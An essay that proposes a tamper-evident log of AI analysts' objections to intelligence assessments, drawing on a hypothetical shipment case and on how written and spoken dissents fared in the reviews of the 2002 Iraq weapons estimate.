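# Keeping a tamper-evident record of AI analysts' disagreements for oversight and post-mortems

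## What is kept, and why it matters

Intelligence analysts often disagree about the assessments they write for officials to act on. American agencies have ways to print or file a human analyst's dissent. AI systems (here called "AI analysts") now draft and check some of the same work, and they can reach different judgments from those their agencies publish. A tamper-evident record of these disagreements logs each objection and its disposition, meaning what the responsible human did about it and why. The log is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, so someone with enough access might still alter it, but the alteration would show. Overseers could use the log to check on the agency, and investigators could use it in a post-mortem, the inquiry that follows a failed assessment.

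In a hypothetical case, a freighter is carrying carbon fibre to a country with a missile programme. Manufacturers use the material in both rocket motor casings and wind turbine blades. A human analyst drafts a short assessment that the shipment is "likely" meant for missiles. The AI analyst that the agency uses to check drafts puts the chance at 30 percent based on the same reporting, because only one source ties the buyer to the missile programme and the buyer has ordered this grade of fibre for turbines before. "Likely" ordinarily means more probable than not, so the two judgments fall on opposite sides of 50 percent. The agency publishes the draft unchanged. Two years later, after the United States has acted on the assessment, the fibre turns up in a wind farm, and an investigator wants to know how the agency reached its view.

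She will find the published assessment and probably much of the reporting behind it, but whether she finds anything else depends on luck. If the 30 percent appeared in a side panel of the drafting software, it may have disappeared when the analyst closed the file. An earlier draft may survive on a shared drive without the comment. The analyst may misremember the number as 40. Even with a saved copy of the comment, she would not know which version of the draft it concerned, which reports the system had, whether anyone with authority read it, or whether somebody wrote or edited it after the news about the wind farm. An official who wants to look careful has as much reason to add an objection afterwards as an official who ignored one has to delete it.

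### From raw report to finished intelligence

Martin, in *AI and expertise*, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating both sensing and sense-making to a service that can do them where they cannot. The sensing produces raw reports, such as an intercepted call or a source's account of a meeting. Each comes with a description of its source and a caveat about reliability, as the former CIA analyst Curlee explains in *What They Want to Hear* (2026), but nobody has yet weighed it against everything else the agencies hold. Analysts do this and write a draft. Supervisors review the draft, other offices or agencies comment on it, and the final version sent to readers is called finished intelligence.

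A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint assessment by the US agencies, goes through the fullest version of this process. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes the steps. The National Intelligence Council, which sits in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, circulates terms of reference that set the main questions and who will draft. One or more analysts write the draft, and senior officials from all the agencies coordinate it, which can take a long time. The agency heads and the Director then consider it and send it to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. Kent (1975), a founder of modern American analysis, listed much the same stages, with a place for formal dissent at the final clearance and for post-mortems afterward. But the agencies produce thousands of assessments a year,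 and very few are NIEs. A paper on one shipment of carbon fibre would normally go through fewer steps, with fewer people who might ask about the 30 percent.

An objection can be lost at any stage, most likely while the analyst is drafting, before anyone else has seen the work. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners who build AI-based analysis, points out that the finished document does not include the alternative hypotheses an analyst entertained or the source biases she weighed. Objections can also be lost when superiors review the draft. Curlee recalls a morning in Baghdad in March 2005 when a general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, an hour before he was to speak to the President. She printed the altered version, and an investigator who had only that printout would have seen nothing wrong with it.

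Coordination between agencies ought to bring disagreement into the open, and often does. An undated CIA paper on estimates affirms the right of any member of the intelligence community to dissent from any part of one. But John McLaughlin, who was in charge of the estimates process before the Iraq war, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that judgments get "watered down in negotiations", according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, and it has resumed on only some of them, according to *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). Fewer joint papers presumably mean fewer occasions on which one agency has to answer another's doubts.

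Even if the objection survives all this, the 30 percent would reach a footnote only if an agency adopted it as its own view. The National Security Act provides for an NIE to include alternate views held by "elements of the intelligence community", where the Council considers it appropriate. An element is an agency or a comparable body, so neither a single human analyst nor an AI system qualifies.

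Agencies can also revise or withdraw an assessment after publishing it. On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 finished products after an advisory board reviewed hundreds from the past decade. The oldest of the three he released dated from January 2015. The agency said the papers fell short of its tradecraft standards and were not politically independent; Curlee replies that the director offered no evidence for this. Whichever is right, an objection to a published judgment loses most of its meaning if nobody can recover the original wording.

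### What AI is meant to do in this work

In 2024 the CIA's publicly described uses of AI were mostly preparatory. The Aspen Institute (2024) listed content triage, translation and transcription, with a platform called OSIRIS as the main example. In a speech on 9 April 2026, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans to use AI more in the analysis itself. He said AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, as well as sort incoming material and flag trends (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*). He also said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

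Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human took part in writing the report and that the AI co-workers should be in all the analytic platforms within two years. Neither outlet identifies the report's subject or readers, so its significance is hard to judge, since an intelligence report could be a routine summary or a contested judgment about missiles.

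Ellis also said that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports him stressing that humans will keep making the important decisions. The CIA has not announced an AI analyst authorized to put its own probability beside a human's, so the shipment case goes slightly beyond the declared plans. But The Decoder lists verifying findings among the planned tasks, and a system that checks a draft against standards of evidence and finds the evidence thin has produced an objection, even if it isn't labeled as one. Drafting can also produce disagreements, though less visibly. If the AI's first version of a key judgment gives 30 percent and the human changes this to "likely", the two versions disagree even though nobody has filed a dissent.

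US intelligence agencies are moving towards wider use of AI. Ratcliffe has said that the CIA cannot wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants AI to help its analysts with tasks that now take days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Some writers in the field expect collection, analysis and dissemination to happen all at once instead of in stages, including in *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), from the CIA's own journal. An assessment that changes by the hour has no final draft to object to, so a log would have to record each objection with the version it refers to.

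No intelligence agency has said publicly that it keeps a tamper-evident log of its AI systems' disagreements with its published judgments, and no known public source describes one. That is weak evidence that none exists, since Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which focuses on Britain, found that agencies do this kind of advanced processing almost entirely in secret. On the public record, a log for AI objections is still a proposal, although channels for human dissent already exist in law and practice.

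### Three reasons to keep an objection

One reason to keep the record is accountability, because somebody should be able to answer for the decision to publish. In the shipment case, this doesn't depend on whether the AI analyst was right. A reviewer who wrote at the time "this source has been reliable on four earlier shipments, 30 percent is too low" made a defensible call that went wrong. A reviewer who never opened the comment made no such judgment, but the published page looks the same in both cases. The record should therefore include both the objection and its disposition, with who decided it and when. Curlee proposes a similar rule for human analysts. She would have Congress require that any recall or substantive revision of a finished product carry a written rationale, preserve the dissents and reach the intelligence committees, so that directors can overrule their analysts, "but not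 in the dark".

Learning from errors requires a different kind of record. The Cipher Brief article proposes that agencies store each judgment as the analyst made it, never revise it, and later score it against what happened. One scoring method it lists is the Brier score, which for a single forecast is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The fibre went to turbines, so the AI analyst's 30 percent probability of missile use scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. If the human meant 70 percent by "likely", that scores 0.49. Had the fibre gone into missiles, the two scores would have been swapped. Because 30 percent is well above zero, one case is almost no evidence of which of the two judges better. Comparing them requires a large number of resolved cases, including those in which the AI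 analyst objected and the humans were right to ignore it, because a log of only its correct warnings would overstate its accuracy.

The same authors built their system to capture human judgments because a model's account of its own reasoning is not a reliable record of why it reached its conclusion. That caution applies directly to AI objections. An investigator can still score the 30 percent, and she can check the explanation that came with it, the single source and the earlier turbine orders, against the reporting. But she should not take that explanation for the cause of the number. The authors also concede that their approach has not yet proved itself over a long period.

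The remaining purpose is to deter quiet suppression. In February 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged it unlikely that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua inside the United States, a finding that undercut the White House's case for using the Alien Enemies Act. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes what followed. The chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Council's leaders to revise the paper so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS". The revision softened the language but kept the judgment. Gabbard then fired the Council's acting chair and his deputy, whom her office accused of politicizing intelligence themselves. The instruction came to light through internal emails and might otherwise have stayed hidden. The article recommends documenting the original language before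 anyone outside the career staff edits it, partly because officials may be more reluctant to press for changes if they know the first version will survive.

This is a reasonable guess about how officials behave, but nobody has tested it on a log of this kind. Curlee writes that direct manipulation is the easiest form of political pressure to recognize, because it leaves evidence, and perhaps the rarest. The more common kind works through the choice of which questions to ask and who gets access, without any order being given. So a log would record the overruled 30 percent, but not that a manager had stopped submitting missile drafts to the AI analyst because its comments were inconvenient. Unlike a human dissenter, an AI analyst has no clearance to lose or career to protect, but the agency can replace it or change its instructions without the publicity of a firing.

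The purposes also conflict. Reviewers who expect investigators to read every disposition may write defensively, which makes the record less useful for learning.

Recording an objection does not ensure that anyone heeds it. Curlee recounts that in 1967 the CIA analyst Samuel Adams objected when General William Westmoreland reduced the estimates of enemy strength in Vietnam. The lower numbers stood until the Tet Offensive exposed them months later. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons included dissents in its printed text. A hurried reader can overlook a log entry more easily than an objection like Adams's or a printed dissent.

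### Who would handle the record, and in what order

The AI analyst produces the objection, and a human analyst or reviewer decides how to resolve it. The agency runs the system and would hold the log, but the log is meant for checking the agency's own conduct, so other bodies also have a role. Under the Federal Records Act, the National Archives approves how long agencies must keep their records. The agency's inspector general audits and investigates from within and also reports to Congress. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence oversee the agencies but depend heavily on what the executive branch sends them. Banco and Landay report that lawmakers briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from Gabbard's office after the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Her team had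 accused lawmakers of leaking.

An agency that wanted such a log would have to work in roughly this order. It would first record the objection while the draft was still open, because nobody can reconstruct it reliably afterwards. It would then secure the entry with hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) and a log that accepts additions but no changes. Next, it would settle the legal questions of whether the entry is a federal record, how long the agency must keep it and how to classify it. If the rules let the agency destroy entries after ninety days, an investigator who arrives two years after the shipment may find nothing, however good the cryptography was. The agency would then arrange access for the inspector general and the committees, and the post-mortem would come last.

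## What recorded and unrecorded dissent did in the Iraq reviews

On 1 October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most also judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American forces invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones, and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991.

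Two American bodies investigated how the agencies had gone so wrong. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote the *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed, went through the estimate weapon by weapon in its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005). Both bodies read thousands of pages of internal documents and interviewed hundreds of officials.

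Some of those officials had objected before the war. Three agencies printed dissents in the estimate, while the officers who doubted the main source on biological weapons mostly raised the matter in meetings, phone calls and short e-mails.

Agencies routinely printed dissents when they coordinated an NIE, but they had little time to coordinate this one. According to the Senate committee, they usually take three to six months over an estimate. They finished this one in under three weeks because senators wanted it before they voted on the war. The first draft went out on 23 September, the agencies argued over it on the 25th, and the National Intelligence Council skipped the usual panel of outside experts. The council's vice chairman later told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

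### The Energy Department and the aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminum alloy. The CIA thought Iraq would turn them into rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. The Energy Department, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets.

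The Department set out its reasons on 17 August 2001 in an eight-page technical note, which the Senate committee summarizes. Iraq had already told international inspectors that it made 81-millimetre rockets from tubes of the same alloy, 900 mm long, with an outer diameter of 81 mm and an inner diameter of 74.4 mm. Those dimensions give a wall 3.3 mm thick, compared with about 1 mm for the known aluminum rotors. The tubes were also about half as wide as the rotor in Iraq's last prototype before the 1991 Gulf War, and the alloy would perform roughly half as well as the materials Iraq had used then. The Department accepted that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes, calling this "credible but unlikely".

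According to the Commission, such small rotors would enrich so little uranium that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines to produce one bomb a year. Iraq was ordering enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department also pointed out that no country seeking the bomb in secret had ever run that many centrifuges.

The CIA answered that the tubes resembled two early centrifuge designs, and that their precision and the secrecy of the purchase made no sense for rockets. In one comparison, it wrongly said that a design by the German engineer Gernot Zippe had walls of 2.8 mm. The Senate committee found that all of Zippe's rotors had walls under 1 mm. The CIA was also more confident because analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own 81-mm rocket.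 The Energy Department had published them a year earlier, in a paper that the two analysts told the Commission they had never received.

A good written objection existed from August 2001, but it did not reach people whose work depended on it. The CIA wrote at least nine more papers mentioning the tubes between July 2001 and July 2002, most of them for senior officials only, so analysts elsewhere had no chance to answer them. George Tenet, who ran both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, told the Senate committee that he first heard of the dispute in September 2002, nearly a year and a half after it began. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2003), a Washington research group that helped make the disagreement public, senior officials spoke publicly about the tubes that month as if nobody disagreed.

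The estimate covered the dissent more fully. A sentence in parentheses in the key judgments, the summary at the front, records that the Department "assesses that the tubes probably are not part of the program". Longer text boxes and an annex gave the technical case. The New York Times reported that Tenet later said "alternative views were shared" with the administration after the agencies had drafted the estimate. The CIA kept telling policymakers that the agencies disagreed, but it added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story".

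Both reviews sided with the Department on the tubes. In its Nuclear Finding 1, the Commission blamed the majority's error on a failure to do proper technical analysis and considered the facts "known or knowable" at the time. In Conclusion 7, the Senate committee found that the CIA had lost its objectivity and kept useful experts out of the debate. For example, the CIA did not invite the Energy Department to take part when it had the tubes tested. One CIA analyst explained that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

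The Department was wrong about the larger question, however. It agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of former nuclear staff, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The Commission called that position flawed in Nuclear Finding 3. The Department's own representative at the drafting meetings denied that anyone had pressured him or his colleagues, but he conceded that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq wasn't rebuilding. The printed dissent did not mention this reluctance, and the reviewers learned of it because somebody was willing to admit it in an interview two years later.

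### The State Department on the nuclear programme

Only one agency, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), rejected the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Its dissent comes at the end of the key judgments in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and the opening paragraph directs readers to it. INR accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making "at least a limited effort" to maintain the relevant capabilities. But it denied that the evidence made "a compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive programme, and it refused to guess when Iraq might have a bomb.

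INR relied on the Energy Department's engineers for the physics of the tubes and added its own observations that Iraq was buying very large quantities, had tested the tubes in a way that pointed to another use, and had taken unusually little care to hide the purchase. The reviews found that INR had been right to think the rest of the case weak. The Commission called the other streams of evidence "very thin" in Nuclear Finding 2. The Senate committee found in Conclusion 1 that the intelligence it received did not support the claim that Iraq was rebuilding.

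INR had also objected to the reports that Iraq was trying to buy uranium in Africa, which it called "highly dubious". It wrote that sentence for a text box in the section on the nuclear programme. While formatting the final version, the Council's staff moved the discussion of the tubes to an annex and split INR's box in two, and they moved the uranium sentence with the tubes by mistake. INR's analysts made further edits to their boxes on 30 September without noticing. The objection ended up on page 84, while the claim it disputed was on page 24, with no sign there that an agency disbelieved it.

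Later papers left out the objection entirely. On 17 December 2002 the CIA's weapons analysts wrote a critique of the declaration Iraq had just made to the United Nations. Their two nuclear points were that Iraq had not explained the tubes and had not acknowledged seeking uranium from Niger. The analysts did not mention INR's disagreement on either point. INR's nuclear analyst remarked on the omission in an e-mail to a colleague at the Energy Department, who replied that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" over the tubes and Niger.

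Two days after that critique, the State Department put the Niger claim in its own fact sheet. The Senate committee could follow the events almost by the minute because the officials had used e-mail. The draft reached INR at 11:28 a.m. At 1:12 p.m., INR's analyst asked for the word "reported" before "efforts to procure uranium from Niger" and warned that INR would not approve the text without it. By then the drafting office had sent the sheet on for publication. The office did not ask for it back, and the sheet appeared without "reported".

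A recorded objection can also succeed once and then be missed when the claim reappears. On 5 October 2002 the CIA sent the White House a memo asking it to remove the uranium claim from the President's upcoming speech in Cincinnati. The next day, after the White House had agreed, the CIA sent a second fax adding that "the evidence is weak". In January 2003 the President said in his State of the Union address that the British government had learned of Iraqi efforts to get uranium from Africa. The Commission found that nobody in the intelligence agencies had asked for that line to be removed. The October memo was about one speech, and nothing linked it to later uses of the claim.

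### The Air Force and unmanned aircraft

The third dissent was much shorter, at two sentences in the key judgments. Most agencies judged that Iraq was developing a small unmanned aircraft "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agent". The Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance thought the aircraft's small size strongly suggested that it was mainly for reconnaissance, though it could in principle carry chemical or biological agents.

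The Senate committee concluded, again in Conclusion 1, that the Air Force's note "more accurately reflected the body of intelligence reporting" than the majority's judgment did. It reached this conclusion without relying on what searchers later found in Iraq. Its staff tried to set aside post-war discoveries until they had worked through the pre-war material, which guards somewhat against hindsight. The committee was able to make the comparison because the agencies could hand over both the exact wording of the dissent and the reports that analysts had in 2002.

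They did not all have the same reports, though. The CIA had told other agencies that Iraq was trying to buy mapping software usable only for the United States, which led many analysts to think Iraq might use the aircraft against American targets. It held back further information about the purchase until well after the estimate came out. The Senate committee called that information essential to a fully informed judgment. A reader of the dissents in October 2002 could not have known which analysts had seen it.

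On 4 October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified white paper on Iraq's weapons that left out almost all of the Air Force's argument. It said that "most analysts" believed the aircraft was for biological weapons, so readers could tell that somebody disagreed, but not which agency or why. The White House released the classified key judgments, with all three dissents, in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

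### Curveball: what people wrote and what they say they said

The estimate's key judgments contain no dissent on biological weapons. The agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had them, largely because they believed it was making them in mobile laboratories. Almost all the intelligence behind that belief came from one Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on his account. The Germans would not let American officers interview him. He turned out to have invented the story, and in May 2004 the CIA recalled his reports.

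Doubts about Curveball had existed for years. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him for a medical evaluation and noticed that he seemed hungover. The officer mentioned this informally to colleagues but did not put it in an e-mail until 4 February 2003, the day before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council. In that e-mail he expressed "a concern with the validity of the information" and asked how thoroughly the Germans had vetted their source.

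An e-mail sent that late had little chance of changing the speech, but it gave investigators a record of the dissent. In 2004 the Senate committee could quote both the e-mail and the reply, in which a manager on the CIA's Iraq task force wrote that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had said. That reply amounts to a disposition, and without it a reader might think nobody had opened the e-mail.

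The more serious warnings were spoken. Tyler Drumheller, who headed the CIA's European operations, says that a German intelligence officer told him over lunch in the early autumn of 2002 that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the German service would deny this if anyone asked. According to Tenet's memoir, the officer later denied having used the word "fabricator" and remembered warning only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify. Prados (2007) presents both accounts in *The Record on Curveball*, a collection of the declassified documents.

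Drumheller says he passed on the warning several times. He says he told John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, in late January 2003 that the source was probably a fabricator, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin told the Commission that he didn't remember any such meeting. Drumheller also says he warned Tenet by telephone around midnight on the night before Powell's speech, and that an exhausted Tenet replied "yeah, yeah". Tenet agrees that he called Drumheller that night, but says the call was earlier in the evening and that he only wanted a phone number.

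McLaughlin answered in a public statement on 1 April 2005, which Prados reproduces. He said he did not remember the meeting and found no trace of it in his calendar, "nor was this view transmitted to me in writing". He argued that if the German had really called Curveball a possible fabricator, somebody should have written a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of the reports. Nobody wrote such a notice. His argument is self-interested, but it is hard to fault as a description of what should have happened.

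Written warnings may have reached McLaughlin. At least one reached his executive assistant. In the days before the speech, Drumheller's division sent the assistant an e-mail saying that the Germans "cannot vouch for the validity of the information". The assistant had also called a meeting about Curveball on 19 December 2002. Drumheller's deputy for the region, whom Prados names as Margaret Henoch, argued there that the agency should not rely on him, and a biological weapons analyst argued just as hard that it should. Afterwards the assistant wrote a summary that presented Curveball as credible and left the doubts until near the end. The assistant told the Commission that he would have used it to brief McLaughlin. McLaughlin recalled only a passing reference to some issues with the source.

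E-mail settled some smaller points. The assistant could not remember a preliminary meeting with Henoch on 18 December, but a follow-up message showed the Commission that it had taken place and that Curveball was its subject. There was no comparable record of the conversations with McLaughlin and Tenet. Two colleagues remembered Drumheller telling them about the McLaughlin meeting, which supports his story but doesn't prove it. The Commission was confident that doubts had reached McLaughlin "in one way or another", but it could not say how strong they were when they reached him. It concluded in Biological Warfare Finding 4 that managers had either given the doubts less weight than the analysts' assurances or thought them too unconvincing to pass on to their superiors.

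It also noticed that the criticism was milder whenever someone wrote it down. Henoch says she told the December meeting that the agency should not rely on Curveball at all, but in an e-mail to colleagues beforehand she wrote that he had been "embellishing, a bit". Officials may well have been more careful on paper because they knew others could read it later. If the operations officers' later accounts are accurate, an investigator with only the e-mails would have underestimated how worried they were.

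A formal notice would not have been enough by itself. Another source, introduced by an Iraqi exile group, provided one report that seemed to confirm the mobile laboratories. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service warned the other agencies that he was a fabricator, but it never recalled the report or attached the warning to it. Analysts had to remember the connection themselves, and by July they were using the report again. It went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech. An official who knew of the warning attended two of the meetings held to check the speech, but he told the Commission that he hadn't realized the information came from that source.

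In Britain, Brian Jones had similar doubts and wrote them down in time. He led the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff that analysed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In September 2002, days before the government published its dossier on Iraq, he sent his superiors a minute saying that the draft overstated the evidence, especially on chemical weapons. They overruled him, partly because of a new report that they considered too sensitive to show his branch, and the dossier went out with the claims he objected to. Because Lord Butler's review of British intelligence had the minute in 2004, it could test both the objection and the reason for rejecting it without relying on Jones's memory. It concluded that managers should have let the specialists see the report, which Britain's foreign intelligence service had withdrawn as unreliable by the time of the review.

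### How far the lesson holds

The printed dissents did not prevent the error either. Anyone cleared to read the estimate could find INR's statement in the summary, but the main judgment stood. Some readers seem to have passed over the dissents. Three days after the White House released the key judgments, the congressman Peter King (2003) entered them in the Congressional Record. He introduced them as "the consensus view of our intelligence agencies" that Saddam was trying to rebuild his nuclear capacity, although the excerpts included INR's refusal to join that view.

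The dissenters were not generally more reliable than everyone else. INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force did not object to the summary's judgments that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, so all three are on record as accepting them. In Conclusion 3, the Senate committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It found this presumption so strong that nobody used the agencies' formal methods for challenging assumptions. A right to dissent does little to correct a belief that everybody holds. An AI analyst that works from the same reports and past assessments as its human colleagues could easily share their presumption, and then it would have no disagreement to log.

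The three dissents are also famous because they were right on the points people remember them for. On the tubes, an investigator could have found confident written opinions on both sides from bodies with relevant expertise, because the Army's rocket specialists had written down their view too. The documents alone did not show which side to believe, so the reviewers had to go back to the dimensions of the rockets and the rotors.

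The reviews also could not trace the dissents' effect on the decision to invade. The President had not authorized the Commission to examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received. The Senate committee left the question of whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence to a second phase. Both found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but that finding concerns only how the agencies wrote the estimate. Neither review established whether a more prominent dissent would have changed anything in the White House or Congress.

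The reviews do support the narrower conclusion that written objections let investigators establish who had disagreed, when and on what grounds, whereas for spoken objections they had to choose between conflicting recollections.

| Dissent | Form of record | Who could find it | What a review could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department on the tubes | Technical note of August 2001; parenthesis, text boxes and annex in the NIE | Analysts who received the note; readers of the NIE | The technical case was available a year before the NIE. Why the Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding came out only in interviews. |
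| INR on the nuclear programme | Statement at the end of the key judgments; text box in the body | Any reader of the classified NIE | Exact wording and grounds before the war |
| INR on African uranium | One sentence in an annex | Readers who got as far as page 84 | How the sentence came to be separated from the claim |
| INR on the Niger fact sheet | E-mail with a time on it | A few State Department offices | That the correction came too late and the drafting office did not act on it |
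| Air Force on unmanned aircraft | Two sentences in the key judgments | Any reader of the classified NIE | That the dissent fitted the reporting better than the majority view |
| Visiting officer on Curveball | Spoken remarks in 2000; e-mail in February 2003 | A few CIA officers | The wording, the date and one manager's reply |
| Henoch on Curveball | E-mail in December 2002; spoken argument at a meeting | Several operations officers; those at the meeting | That she objected, and a milder version of what she says she argued |
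| Drumheller on Curveball | Spoken warnings to McLaughlin and Tenet | Only the people present | Conflicting accounts |
| Jones on the British dossier | Written minute to his superiors | His superiors; later the Butler review | The objection, and whether the reason for overruling it was sound |

A log meant to help such reviewers would have to keep each objection in its original wording, because the doubts about Curveball grew weaker as people summarized them. It would also have to link the objection to the exact sentence it disputes and the draft version containing that sentence. INR's sentence on uranium was correct but of little use because it appeared 60 pages away from the claim it disputed. The link should remain when someone copies the claim into another document. The warning about the second source and the CIA's memo on the Cincinnati speech both failed because they had no such link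 to later uses of the claims.

The record would also need the grounds for the objection and the reports the AI analyst had at the time, so that a reviewer could judge the objection against the evidence, as the Senate committee did for the Air Force. Besides the disposition, the record should show who received the objection and whether they opened it. This would protect an official in McLaughlin's position from blame for a warning that reached only his assistant, and prevent him from denying one that had reached him.

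The lack of recorded dissent on biological weapons suggests that the log would also need to list the judgments the AI analyst reviewed and accepted. If the log holds only objections, a missing entry could mean that the analyst agreed with a judgment or that nobody asked it to check. If the agencies had kept a list of accepted judgments in 2002, it would have shown repeated agreement that Iraq had weapons it did not have.

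## Recording an AI analyst's objection

Before an agency can log disagreements, it has to decide what counts as one. The nearest existing rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues for all the intelligence agencies. Under its seventh tradecraft standard, papers should fully consider "significant differences in analytic judgment, such as between two IC [intelligence community] analytic elements" and bring them to readers' attention.

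The directive doesn't define "significant", but it gives a scale for measuring a difference. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, and "likely" 55 to 80. In the shipment case, the human analyst wrote "likely", while the AI analyst's 30 percent counts as "unlikely". The two judgments are at least 25 points apart, and the "roughly even chance" band lies between them.

A change of band is a poor test of disagreement by itself, though. Estimates of 79 and 81 percent fall in different bands but mean practically the same thing, while 56 and 79 share a band. An agency could instead count a disagreement whenever the model's figure is at least ten points outside the percentage range for the published word. But that threshold is arbitrary, and the agency could raise it until no disagreements counted. Logging the model's figure for every judgment it checks would be safer,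 because readers could apply their own threshold later.

Some objections do not involve a number. The directive separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgment is, and it forbids combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. An AI analyst might accept "likely" but object that a single source cannot support "high confidence". It might also object that a paper misdescribes a source or leaves out a plausible alternative. These objections belong in the log too, because the directive has standards for describing sources and for considering alternatives.

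### Whether an AI system is an "analytic element"

Section 603 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would make this part of the directive a legal duty by writing analytic standards into the National Security Act. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) describes the section as codifying Directive 203. Any "all-source" product (one that draws on several types of intelligence) would have to disclose significant differences in judgment, and the bill gives the same example of two analytic elements. Most of these products would also need a section explaining their tradecraft, including how it addresses these differences. Products under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief would be exempt.

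Neither text defines "analyst" or "analytic element". There is a case for including an AI system, because "such as" makes a difference between two elements only one example of the differences covered. Both texts also define a judgment as a conclusion based on intelligence information, analysis and assumptions. Neither requires that a person reach it, so the AI analyst's 30 percent fits the definition.

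The case against is stronger. The directive consistently describes analysts as people, who should be aware of their own assumptions, receive annual training, and can raise concerns without fear of reprisal. The National Security Act's rule on dissents in NIEs uses "element" in a sense that excludes an AI system, which looks more like a tool that an element uses to reach its judgment. Agencies would also have a practical reason to insist on this reading, since otherwise they might have to pass on every substantial comment their software generates.

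An agency that published "likely" without mentioning the 30 percent would therefore probably comply with both texts. But it could still choose to require a log, because the directive already allows agencies to add standards and section 603 would let agency heads issue guidance that expands on the statutory ones. Section 703 of the bill covers AI agents separately and includes a clause on logging.

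Under the directive, human analysts can also raise concerns within their own agency about bias or politicization, and then take them to ODNI's Analytic Ombuds, who handles complaints in confidence. An AI analyst cannot file a complaint, but a human colleague could take its logged objection to the Ombuds.

The bill is not yet law. The latest step in LegiScan's history of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the committee's written report of 5 August 2026. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). The previous year's act became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's website. Section 603 could become law the same way. Directive 203 remains on ODNI's list of *Intelligence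 Community Directives*, with a notice that all the policies are being reviewed.

### What goes in an entry

An entry for the shipment might look like this. The details are hypothetical, like the case.

| Field | Shipment case |
|---|---|
| Judgment disputed | "The carbon fibre is likely meant for the missile programme" (first key judgment) |
| Draft version | Draft 3, saved in full |
| Time | 4 March, 10:42, while the draft was open |
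| Model's probability | 30 percent before seeing the draft (ten runs, all between 25 and 35); 35 percent after seeing it (ten runs) |
| Model's confidence | Low |
| Model's reasons | Only one source ties the buyer to the missile programme. The buyer has ordered this grade of fibre for turbines before. |
| Sources | Eleven reports, listed by number; the human analyst used the same eleven |
| Model and settings | Exact version, randomness setting, reasoning effort, search tools |
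| Instructions | Standing instructions and the question, word for word |
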